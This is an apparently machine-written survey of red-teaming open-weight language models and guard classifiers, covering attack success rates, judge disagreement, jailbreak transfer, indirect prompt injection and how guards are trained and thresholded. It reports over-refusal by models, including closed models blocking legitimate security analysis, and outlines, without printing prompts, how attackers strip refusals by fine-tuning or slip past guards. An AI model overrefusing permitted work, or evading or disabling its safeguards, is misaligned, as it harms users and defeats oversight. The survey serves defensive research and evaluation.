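# Red-teaming open-weight language models and guard classifiers

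## What open-weight models, guard classifiers and red-teaming are

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly computing which fragment of a word should come next. It does this using its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights as files, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it and alter it. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the models remotely.

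A guard classifier, or guard, is a separate model that reads a request or a reply and labels it as allowed or not allowed under a written policy. Developers often publish guards as open-weight models too. The target model is the model that answers the user, and a target model with guards before and after it is a safeguard pipeline. Red-teaming means trying to make such a system break its rules, in order to find and fix the failures.

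### Open weights, open source and recall

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places models on a scale by how much access outsiders have. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, people can use it through an app, send it requests from their own software, or fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) without downloading its weights. Next come models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. Still more open releases add the training data and code, with or without limits on use.

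"Open source" properly refers to the far end of that scale. In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative requires code, data and parameters under legal terms that it approves. Developers need not release the training data itself, only enough information about it for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system (BigDATAwire, 2024). Meta's Llama models don't meet the definition because their licence restricts use and Meta publishes the code for running them but not the code for training them. The difference matters a good deal to researchers studying how a model was made, but much less to someone who wants to remove its safeguards, since the weights are enough for that. The term open-weight therefore covers every model with downloadable weights, whether or not its data and code are public.

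A company that runs a closed model can withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI returned to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that episode with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Deleting the Hugging Face page would stop many casual users, but anyone who had already downloaded the model would still have a copy and could post it elsewhere. A corrected version would help only the users who chose to install it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company cannot add protections or revoke access once the model is released.

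### Where safety can sit

Developers and providers can put safety measures in four places, and a downloaded file carries only some of them.

| Place | What happens there | Does it travel with the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer leaves out dangerous material, so that the model does not learn it | Yes, until someone trains the knowledge back in |
| Target model | Refusal training makes the model itself decline harmful requests | Yes, but whoever holds the weights can undo it |
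| Guards | A separate model checks requests, replies or both | No; the user may install a guard, replace it or leave it out |
| Provider's account checks and monitoring | The company identifies customers, watches for misuse and closes accounts | No |

OpenAI used both of the safety measures that are built into a model's weights when it made gpt-oss. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company filtered the model's initial training text, focusing mostly on hazardous biology, and cut several biology datasets by about half. It then trained the model to refuse unsafe requests. Filtering is meant to keep knowledge out of the model, whereas refusal training changes what the model does with knowledge it still has. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that the effects of filtering last best when it removes a whole scientific field,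 and that it does little against general traits such as toxicity.

The same authors consider guards valuable to release alongside a model but trivial for its holder to switch off. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, calls the safeguards of open-weight models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. That is too strong for ordinary users, who run the model as released, with its refusal training intact. Businesses that build products on open-weight models also have their own reasons to add guards. Cappos's claim is much closer to the truth when a determined attacker has the model on his own machine.

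Account checks require a company that controls users' access to the model. When Anthropic learned that people had used its closed Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned the accounts and reported them. Nobody can do this for a model running on a private computer. A firm that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can set up the same checks, but they cover only its own customers.

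### Red-teaming and its measures

Most red-teaming of language models follows one pattern. The tester takes a list of harmful requests and sends them to the system, either plainly or inside a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a system to answer a request it ought to refuse. A judge, either a person or another model, then decides whether each reply counts as harmful or as a refusal. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attacker obtains a harmful answer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it for a single harmful behaviour *y* and *N* test prompts as

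ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the target model's reply to prompt *x*ᵢ, and *c* is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Studies differ in how many attempts they allow for each request, and an attacker with ten tries will usually do better than an attacker with one.

To see how the other measures fit together, suppose a tester sends ten harmful and ten harmless requests to a pipeline with one guard in front of the target model.

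- The guard flags seven of the harmful requests. Its recall, the share of harmful items that it flags, is 70%.
- It also flags one harmless request. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags, is 10%.
- Three harmful requests reach the target model, which refuses one and answers two. The attack success rate is two in ten, or 20%.
- Nine harmless requests reach the target model, which refuses one of them. Over-refusal, the loss of legitimate requests at either stage, comes to two in ten, or 20%.

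The guard missed 30% of the harmful requests, but the attacker succeeded with only 20% because the target model caught one of the requests the guard missed. Testing a guard alone therefore gives different numbers from testing the whole pipeline, even for the same product. Results also depend on how many requests are harmful. If only ten requests in 10,000 were harmful, the same guard would stop seven of them and about a thousand harmless ones. Blocking harmless requests can hinder legitimate work. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents, closed models blocked its analysis as a suspected attack, and it used open-weight models for the work.

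Suppose a model gives harmful answers to two of ten prompts, and one of those answers is an obvious joke. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counts both as successful attacks, for a success rate of 20%. A judge that checks whether the text could do any harm excludes the joke, for a rate of 10%. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. They then had eight judges from those papers score identical replies from two Llama models. Under a fairly weak attack, a human annotator counted 4.2% of one model's replies and 5.0% of the other's as successes. The judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of the judges disagreed about which model was weaker. All eight judges gave a much stronger attack a higher success rate than the weak one,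 by 58 to 91 percentage points.

The human labels came from a single annotator, so they are a reference point more than ground truth. Still, a gap of a few points between studies with different judges means very little, while a gap of fifty points would probably remain if the judge changed. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) also criticizes many test sets for counting any reply other than a refusal as a success, even if it gives instructions that would not work.

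Guards and judges can also be the same software. Wan and colleagues found that 39 of the 76 papers used a classifier to score replies, most often Llama Guard, which Meta built as a guard. If one classifier both protects a system and scores the test, it can let a harmful reply through and then score that reply as safe.

### Origins

Red-teaming began in the US military's Cold War simulations in the 1960s, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), and two papers from 2022 did much to shape its use on language models. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to write half a million questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot and a classifier to find the offensive replies, of which there were 18,444 (3.7%). When they trained the question-writing model to provoke more offensive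 replies, the rate passed 40%, but the model repeatedly exploited the same weakness, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic instead paid 324 crowdworkers to talk a chatbot into bad behaviour. They published the 38,961 attacks, about 80% of which came from some 50 workers. Anthropic's models trained on human preferences between replies became harder to attack as they grew larger, but its other models did not. At every size, the hardest models to attack were those for which the researchers generated sixteen replies and kept the least harmful, though these models tended to stay harmless by being evasive.

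Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) soon used that collection of attacks to build a guard, described in *Llama Guard*. They took opening prompts from it, generated new replies, had Meta's own red team label the 13,997 prompts and responses, and trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on part of the result. Meta released the weights in December 2023, making Llama Guard one of the early open guards. Shared test sets followed within months. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine incompatible set-ups in earlier work, and found that changing only the permitted length of a reply could move the attack success rate by up to 30%. Their test set, HarmBench, fixed such settings and offered 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of them involving images. In its first trial, of 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, no attack or defence worked in every case, and larger models were no more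 robust than small ones. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, paired each of 100 harmful behaviours with a harmless one on the same topic, so that testers could also measure over-refusal. They also compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts. A judge that matched strings of text counted 64.2% of the harmless items as jailbreaks, Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the real ones, and the best judge, a general-purpose Llama 3 model with a special prompt, agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), JailbreakBench and other broad test sets still each define their own types of hazard, so results for a given type do not carry over from one test set to another.

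### Kinds of evidence and the questions they answer

What a test can establish depends on what the tester can see and change. With black-box access, a tester sees only the system's outputs, as a customer would. White-box access adds the weights and internal states, and an open-weight release gives everyone this access.

The easiest way to test a guard is with a fixed set of prompts, which the tester chooses beforehand and does not change in response to the defence. This measures how much of a known list the guard catches and how often it raises false alarms. Finding out whether the guard would hold against a person who learns from each failure requires an adaptive test, in which the attacker changes the attempt according to what the defence does. Chao and colleagues note that, for defences in general, attacks prepared on an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success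 rate.

Testers run a guard and a target model together to find out what reaches the user, which they can't determine from either component's score alone. They also send the same requests to several released models and compare the replies to see how much the models themselves differ in what they refuse.

All of this assumes that the attacker doesn't change the model. Tampering means changing the weights or internal states after release, by fine-tuning or direct editing, and tampering tests show which safeguards survive when an attacker has the model file. In malicious fine-tuning, a form of tampering, testers themselves train the model further to remove refusals or raise dangerous capability, so that they can estimate the worst case. A developer deciding whether to publish the model can compare the result with what is already available. The difference is the marginal risk, the harm that a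 release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. How much it should count is part of the dispute over open release.

Learning what people do with models and guards requires observing these systems in use. This is hard for open-weight models because no company sees all the traffic, so researchers have to infer usage from downloads, modified copies and known incidents.

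## Why testers choose open models and open guards

Testers have far more control over experiments on open-weight models than on closed ones, because they can run open-weight models without going through a company.

### Control over the experiment

A provider can change a closed model between tests, and outsiders can't repeat an experiment on a version it has withdrawn. A downloaded model file stays the same, so *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) could compare old and new generations of Llama on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about demographic groups. Over-refusal rose from 6.62% for Llama-2-7B to 8.61% for Llama-3.1-8B, while unsafe output stayed below 0.12%.

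A fixed version of a model can still give different replies to the same prompt, because models usually choose each word fragment partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, varying the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random choices) and the temperature (the setting for how random they are). For 6.7% to 12.0% of prompts, depending on the model, the decision to refuse was highly unstable across runs. Someone with the weights can at least set both values, report them, and run each prompt several times.

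Running a prompt many times is much easier without a provider's limits on requests. For *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) sent 10,329 jailbreak prompts to each of 20 open-weight models and collected ten replies to each prompt, or about two million replies. A provider that monitors for misuse might well have closed their account long before they finished.

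Price can also limit testing. In *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a study of attacks on the memory of AI agents, researchers adapted their attacks to GPT-5-mini but found it too expensive to do the same for the larger GPT-5, so they reused the prompts they had developed on the smaller model. The success rate fell from 85% on GPT-5-mini to 0% on GPT-5 with one type of memory, but only from 80% to 70% with another. The researchers expected that a full adaptive test would have found more successful attacks on GPT-5. Open-weight models also cost money to run, but the tester pays for hardware rather than for each query.

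Some experiments are impossible without the weights. Gradients show how a small change to an input or a weight would alter the output, and activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it reads a prompt. Angell and his co-authors used activations to measure how similarly two models represent text. They gave both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts, recorded the activations about four-fifths of the way through each model's layers, and noted which 100 other prompts lay closest to each prompt. Their measure is

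similarity = neighbour links that both models share / neighbour links found in either model

If two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, they share 50 of the 150 distinct links for each prompt, a similarity of 0.33. A customer who sees only a closed model's replies can't calculate this similarity.

Testers can also change one part of an open system without changing the rest. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), researchers ran small models with 16 bits for each weight and again with 4, a common form of compression. Across all the models, over-refusal barely changed, from 18.6% to 19.1%, but it rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Because the researchers gave each model the same prompts before and after compression, they could attribute these changes to the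 compression.

Testers can also remove a target model's guards, though with a closed model they normally need the provider's help. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared the open-weight Kimi K3 with closed US models, they tested the closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Ordinary customers can't repeat that test because the public versions have the safeguards on.

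Finally, testers of an open-weight model can work with the same material as an attacker. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that red teams using publicly available tools can imitate real attacks more closely than black-box probing allows. CAISI took a similar approach to DeepSeek's models, using public jailbreak prompts and running the weights locally instead of going through the company's service (TechRepublic, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). Attackers can also tamper with the model itself, however, and CAISI warns that its assessment of another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, covers only prompt-based jailbreaks.

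### Guards as separate targets

Testers can measure a separately published guard's recall and false positive rate without running a target model, by testing the guard on requests or replies that people have already labelled.

If the guard gives a numerical score, testers can also change the threshold above which it blocks. Suppose a guard scores ten harmful and ten harmless requests from 0 to 1. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags eight of the harmful requests and three of the harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduces these to six and one, so recall falls from 80% to 60% and the false positive rate from 30% to 10%, although the guard is unchanged. Someone who sees only which requests a finished product blocks can't tell whether the guard is poor or the operator chose an unsuitable threshold.

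In a closed product, it can be hard to tell even which component refused. *UniSAFE* (2026), a test of models that handle both text and images, separated cases where the system returned an error or nothing at all from cases where the model wrote a refusal. This works only when the two look different from outside. *RefusalBench* (2026) sent identical prompts about biological research to many models, and their refusal rates differed by as much as 94.5 percentage points. The high rates were concentrated at Anthropic, and nearly all of its refusals carried the same safety-policy code. The paper attributes the effect to the company's service as a whole and not to the weights of its models, and outside testers can hardly be more specific than that.

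With an open guard and an open target model, the tester can record each one's decision. If a harmless request fails, the record shows whether the guard blocked it or the target model refused it. If a harmful answer reaches the user, the tester can see how the guard classified the request and the reply. This kind of record is especially useful for studying a whole pipeline, as FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, and UK AISI have done together.

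Angell and colleagues recommend external guard classifiers partly because developers can audit, tune and upgrade them without retraining the target model.

### Whether weaknesses carry over to closed models

Tests of open models are more useful if their findings also apply to closed ones. Bengio and colleagues warn that malicious actors may use open-weight models to identify vulnerabilities in similar closed models, because providers' controls and monitoring make such flaws harder to find on the closed models directly. Testers can use the same method to find flaws to fix.

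*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) supported this idea by reporting "a notable degree of transfer" from open to closed models. Its method has become less effective against newer models. In the tests of *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), the transfer version of the 2023 method succeeded in 31.33% of attempts against GPT-4.1 and in none against GPT-5.

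Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) soon cast doubt on the 2023 result. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, they tried attacks of this type on 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent. The attacks' success depended heavily on how developers had trained the target. Models trained on preferences between replies were extremely hard to break, even when the researchers prepared the attack on the same model. Models fine-tuned on example answers refused many plainly harmful requests but were easy to break with these attacks.

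Angell and colleagues offer a more general explanation. Among the 380 ordered pairs of their 20 models, the strength of a jailbreak on one model predicted its success on another better when the two models represented text similarly. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The researchers then trained models to imitate other models' answers to harmless questions. This raised similarity from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair, and jailbreaks transferred more often in all three pairs they tried, which is fairly good evidence that similarity helps cause transfer. However, outsiders can't measure a closed model's activations, so they can't use the similarity score to predict transfer to closed models, the case that interests them most.

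Attacks do not always transfer, even between closely related models. *Snare* (2026), a paper on defences, optimized strings of text against three base models and then tried them on lightly fine-tuned versions of the same models, where the success rate dropped to zero. This seems to conflict with Angell's finding, but the difference may be due to the type of attack. Strings tuned to the exact weights of one model probably transfer less well than the ready-made strategies in Angell's set.

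The largest recent test of transfer concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads while working for a user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition supported by UK AISI and several AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

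None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same attacks succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. An attack that defeats a well-defended closed model is therefore likely to threaten open ones too, but a tester who searched for flaws on a weak open model would have learned almost nothing about Opus 4.5.

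Chance doesn't explain the zero. When the organisers repeated successful attacks on the same model, some failed, but on many models at least half worked again. Participants could also adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. Differences in general ability explain little of the pattern either. Scores on a difficult science test correlated only weakly with attack success (r = −0.31), and with so few models that correlation could easily be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on a model's family and training than on its general ability.

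Jailbreak studies from the same year found more transfer, though it varied just as much with the target. In *JailBound* (2026), prompts developed on the open-weight Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on average 17.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% against GPT-5.1 and 47.5% against Gemini 3 Pro. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), attacks found on gpt-oss-120b succeeded against two newer Claude models only 15.0% and 17.5% of the time, and attacks found on smaller open models did not reliably transfer to the largest one.

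Rates like these mean little unless we know how often the plain request succeeds. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), an attack prepared on a 7-billion-parameter open model succeeded 26% of the time on GPT-5 and 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With no attack, the rates were 24% and 30%. There was practically no transfer, though the 26% and 20% alone would have suggested a moderate amount.

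### Where open models are poor stand-ins

Small models are the cheapest to test, and for ordinary requests they may be a reasonable guide to larger models in the same family. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, refusal behaviour differed less across sizes and generations within a family than it did between families. But this doesn't hold for every property. The two Qwen2.5 models whose over-refusal moved in opposite directions under compression differ mainly in size, so a tester who had tried only the smaller one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the larger.

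Compression causes a further problem, because users often run a compressed copy of a model when the tester examined the original. A compressed copy may no longer be safe even if it still answers questions well. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), one 4-bit format failed the study's checks for one of six models, and the researchers conclude that compressed versions need their own safety tests.

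Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company instead of downloading them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined this market using data from late 2025, when 23 of the 29 providers in the sample offered DeepSeek-V3 or R1. Providers offering a model under the same name can differ in their safety filters, how much they compress the model and how much text they let it read at once. The study measured factors such as price, speed and reliability, so it doesn't show how much safety varies. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) statistically compared the output of hosted Llama models with that of the weights Meta had published. Some services differed more from the published weights than a completely different model would have. Testers may therefore learn little about a particular hosted service from the downloaded file, and should check the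 service directly. This needn't cost much, since all three audits of the cheapest service came to less than two cents in total.

A laboratory pipeline also lacks a provider's account checks and monitoring. Suppose an attack succeeds once in 200 attempts. A tester with the weights can make all 200 in an afternoon, but a provider might notice the pattern and close the account after 20. The laboratory result then overstates the danger to the hosted service, though it is a fair estimate for a copy on the attacker's own computer. The result can also understate the danger if the hosted service has weaknesses of its own, such as in the software that passes requests between the guard and the target model.

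### What attackers and defenders gain

Nearly everything that makes open models convenient for testers also helps attackers. They too can make unlimited attempts in private, read gradients and activations, and try a method on an open model before using it on a closed one. Publishing test results can help them further. To limit this, Dziemian and colleagues publicly released only 95 attacks on Qwen, none of which had worked on any closed model. They gave each company the attacks on its own models and shared the full collection with UK AISI and CAISI.

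Supporters of open release reply that defenders can study and repair what they can inspect. In a July 2026 letter quoted by CBS News, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that open models "allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated." Tse and colleagues add that defenders can adapt open models and run them on their own machines when they investigate vulnerabilities or respond to an attack, without depending on a few closed providers. The transfer of jailbreaks between models may also help defenders. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates whether jailbreaks aimed at large models also work on small ones. If they do, a small model could provide a warning before the large one answers.

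The reply is strongest for people who maintain their own systems. A business that finds a gap in its guard can retrain it, change its threshold or install another guard without waiting for a provider. The reply is weaker for everyone else because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a flaw in a popular open-weight model spreads to the products built on it, and their developers may never install the fix.

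## How a guard classifier enforces a policy

### One request through the pipeline

Suppose someone asks a shop's chatbot how to open a padlock without the key, and the shop runs a safeguard pipeline with a guard at each end. The input guard scores the request between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning that the request is more likely to break the policy. If the shop blocks at 0.5 and the request scores 0.35, the request passes. The target model then writes an answer, and the output guard scores it. If the answer scores 0.2, the software delivers it unchanged. If it scores 0.7, the software discards it and sends a fixed refusal. If the request had scored 0.6, the customer would have received the refusal before the target model wrote anything.

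McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, describe such a pipeline as a wrapper around the target model. In their notation, q is the request, m is the target model and m(q) is its answer. The guards f_q and f_r score the request and the response, and t_q and t_r are the thresholds at which they block. The user receives m(q) only if

f_q(q) < t_q and f_r(m(q)) < t_r

If either guard blocks the exchange, the pipeline returns a refusal or an empty reply. The target model can also refuse on its own, and that refusal, m(q), normally passes both guards.

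Operators sometimes change the order to save time. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a set-up in which the software sends the request to the guard and the target model simultaneously and interrupts the conversation if the guard flags a violation. OpenAI sometimes runs a slow internal classifier in the background and intervenes if the classifier detects unsafe content, according to its *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). Users wait less this way, but they may read part of a harmful answer before the software withdraws it.

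An input guard has to judge a request before the model has answered it. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America and gets a harmful answer, which is to steal one from a zoo. An output guard has the opposite problem, because a reply such as "about two hours on a low heat" means little without the question.

A whole-conversation guard, or transcript classifier, reads the request and the answer together. McKenzie and colleagues left transcript classifiers out of their pipelines because wording that gets a request past the input guard might also get it past one. They still expect real pipelines to use transcript classifiers for ambiguous cases.

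### From a written policy to a score

Before Llama Guard, a developer who wanted a guard could use a tool built for moderating online comments, such as Google's Perspective API. Inan and colleagues objected that none of these tools treated moderating the user's messages and moderating the assistant's replies as separate tasks, and that each tool enforced a fixed policy. Because Llama Guard is a language model, they could write the policy into its prompt.

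Llama Guard's prompt has four parts: a numbered list of hazard categories, with a description of what each allows and forbids; an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant; the conversation; and the required form of the verdict. The model then generates the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, for an unsafe verdict, the numbers of the violated categories. An operator can substitute other categories without retraining the model and add two to four examples of each.

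Category descriptions matter as much as the names. Under Llama Guard's original policy on suicide and self-harm, any reply to someone who expresses an intention to harm themselves is a violation if it doesn't link to health resources, even if the reply is supportive.

A language model gives every possible next word fragment a probability, so to get a score the software can read off the probability of "unsafe" as the first word of the verdict. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a guard that works similarly, except that its prompt contains one policy at a time and asks whether the text violates it. The answer must begin with "Yes" or "No", and the score is

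score = (P(Yes)^(1/T) + α) / (P(Yes)^(1/T) + P(No)^(1/T) + 2α)

where P(Yes) and P(No) are the probabilities of the two words, and T and α are constants that the operator can adjust. Google's tests used T = 1 and α = 0, which leaves P(Yes) divided by the sum of the two probabilities. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "No" of 0.6, the score is 0.3/0.9, or 0.33. Raising either constant pulls the score towards 0.5. With α at 0.1, for instance, it becomes 0.4/1.1, or 0.36.

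ShieldGemma's overall score for a text is the highest of its scores for the separate policies. An operator can also give each policy its own threshold. A site for medical students might block hate speech at 0.3 but sexual content only at 0.8. But ShieldGemma has to run once for each policy, whereas Llama Guard can check a whole list in one run.

To choose a threshold, an operator can score 1,000 harmless requests and pick the value that only ten of them reach. Blocking at that value gives a false positive rate of 1% on similar requests, but it also determines the recall, which the operator has to accept. To compare guards fairly, McKenzie and colleagues used the same approach and set the thresholds so that every pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests, a rate they consider impractically high for most applications.

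The two thresholds in a pipeline can differ. The Qwen Team distinguishes a "trust-but-verify" approach, which lets borderline requests through on the assumption that the target model will answer them safely, from one that blocks risky requests before they reach the model. An operator who prefers the first approach would set t_q high and rely more on the output guard.

Some software doesn't return the score. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* documentation describes a tool for running Llama Guard 3 that returns only the verdict and the violated categories. The pipeline rule still works if "safe" counts as 0 and "unsafe" as 1, but every threshold between those values gives the same result.

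### Guards that report more than harm

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents a guard that gives three separate labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The paper explains why the labels are separate with the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The target model might explain how, or it might refuse because it mistakes the question for one about violence. Both replies are harmless, so a guard that judges only harm can't detect the over-refusal. WildGuard does not identify the type of harm.

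IBM's guard covers a wider range of faults. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes a general category for harm and narrower ones for social bias, profanity, violence, sexual content and unethical behaviour. The guard looks for jailbreaks only in requests. For systems that retrieve documents to help answer a question, it also checks whether the documents are relevant, whether the answer agrees with them, and whether it addresses what the user asked. An answer that gave the wrong date for a film's premiere would fail the second check if the retrieved document gave the right one. For each risk, the guard returns "Yes" or "No" with a confidence score, and users can define their own risks.

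Labeling content only as safe or unsafe can hide disagreement about the policy. Rao and colleagues had three people label each item in a test set and measured how far the labelers' agreement exceeded chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.72 on whether a response was a refusal, but only 0.55 on whether a request was harmful and 0.50 on whether a response was harmful. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose policy applies. The operator treats this content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. A children's service and a newspaper can therefore use the same guard with different rules, though the label doesn't settle whether the content is harmful.

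Qwen3Guard also comes in a version that checks a reply while the target model is still writing it. An ordinary guard would have to process the whole reply again at each check. Checking a reply of 320 word fragments after every 32 would require it to process 1,760 fragments in total. The streaming version classifies each new fragment as it arrives, without processing the earlier ones again. It flags a reply only when two fragments in a row look unsafe or controversial, so a single odd fragment can't stop the reply. In about 86% of the 813 replies in the Qwen Team's test, the first flag fell within the sentence that human annotators had marked as the first bad one. The user will already have seen any text before the flag, unless the operator briefly delays showing it.

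OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to reason from whatever policy the operator puts in the prompt and to write out that reasoning along with the label. An operator that changes its rules can therefore edit the policy instead of collecting thousands of new examples. It can also read the reasoning to see why the guard blocked something, although OpenAI warns that the reasoning may include invented material that doesn't reflect the policy.

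OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform. The model also has difficulty applying several policies at once. In OpenAI's own test of this, the larger version got every label right for only 46.3% of texts.

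### How developers train guards

Developers train all these guards by taking an existing language model and training it further. They differ most in how they obtain the labels.

| Guard | Built from | Labelled examples for training | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta, 2023) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | About 10,500 | Safe or unsafe, with categories |
| ShieldGemma (Google, 2024) | Gemma 2, with 2, 9 or 27 billion | 10,500, plus altered copies | A probability for each policy |
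| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI, 2024) | Mistral, 7 billion | 86,759 | Request harm, response harm, refusal |
| Granite Guardian (IBM, 2024) | Granite 3.0, with 2 or 8 billion | 8,000 from the first two rounds of human labelling, plus synthetic and other data | Yes or no for each risk, with a confidence score |
| Qwen3Guard (Qwen Team, 2025) | Qwen3, with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Over 1.19 million | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with categories |
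| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI, 2025) | gpt-oss, 20b and 120b versions | No figure given | A label under the supplied policy, with reasoning |

Meta's red team labelled far more examples for some of Llama Guard's categories than for others. The full collection, including the test set, had 3,915 requests about planning crimes and only 89 about suicide and self-harm.

Inan and colleagues also wanted the guard to follow the policy in its prompt instead of memorizing the original one. For some training examples, they deleted the violated categories from the prompt and changed the correct verdict to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers. The guard should then classify a request about illegal drugs as unsafe if the prompt lists drugs as a hazard, and as safe otherwise.

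Google used far more synthetic data, which made up most of the roughly 134,000 examples it assembled. It selected 15,000 for labelling, favouring varied examples that were hard to classify, which an earlier Gemma model had scored near 0.5. Three people labelled each selected example, and Google used the majority label. Google then copied the training examples, changed the gender, nationality or religion mentioned, and kept the original label, so that naming a group would not by itself change the classifier's verdict.

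Padhi and colleagues at IBM used a similar method to find hard cases. Three people labelled each of 7,000 requests and replies, and the team trained an early version of Granite Guardian on the results. They then used that version to find 1,000 more examples for which its classification was very uncertain, and sent those to the annotators too. They also added synthetic examples of jailbreaks and of errors involving retrieved documents.

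For WildGuard, Rao and colleagues collected jailbreak techniques from real conversations and applied them to both harmful and harmless requests, so that the guard wouldn't learn to treat every elaborate prompt as an attack. Leaving these examples out of training made the guard noticeably worse at judging such prompts. GPT-4 supplied many of the labels. When people checked a sample of 500, they agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of the labels for request harm and 95% of those for refusal, but only 82% of those for response harm. A guard trained on these labels may well learn some of GPT-4's mistakes, particularly about response harm.

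The Qwen Team also used language models to label its data, combining their votes. It paired unsafe requests with harmless ones of the same form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the guard wouldn't flag requests just for containing the word "make".

To find controversial cases, the team split the data in two and trained a strict model and a loose model on each half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples. It then ran each pair of models on the half they weren't trained on and marked an example as controversial if the two disagreed. The report contradicts itself about which proportion makes a model stricter, so another team would have to work that out before repeating the method.

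The streaming version needed a label for every word fragment. The team cut each bad reply short at successive points and had several models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, a separate model judged whether the text up to that point was already unsafe. This second test was necessary because a model may continue an innocent opening in a harmful way. The team marked the first point that failed both tests as the start of the unsafe part.

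Meta, Google and IBM have since released successors. Llama Guard 3 uses 14 hazard categories from MLCommons, an industry consortium. It works in eight languages and classifies a reply together with the request. Llama Guard 4 takes images as well as text. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) moderates images.

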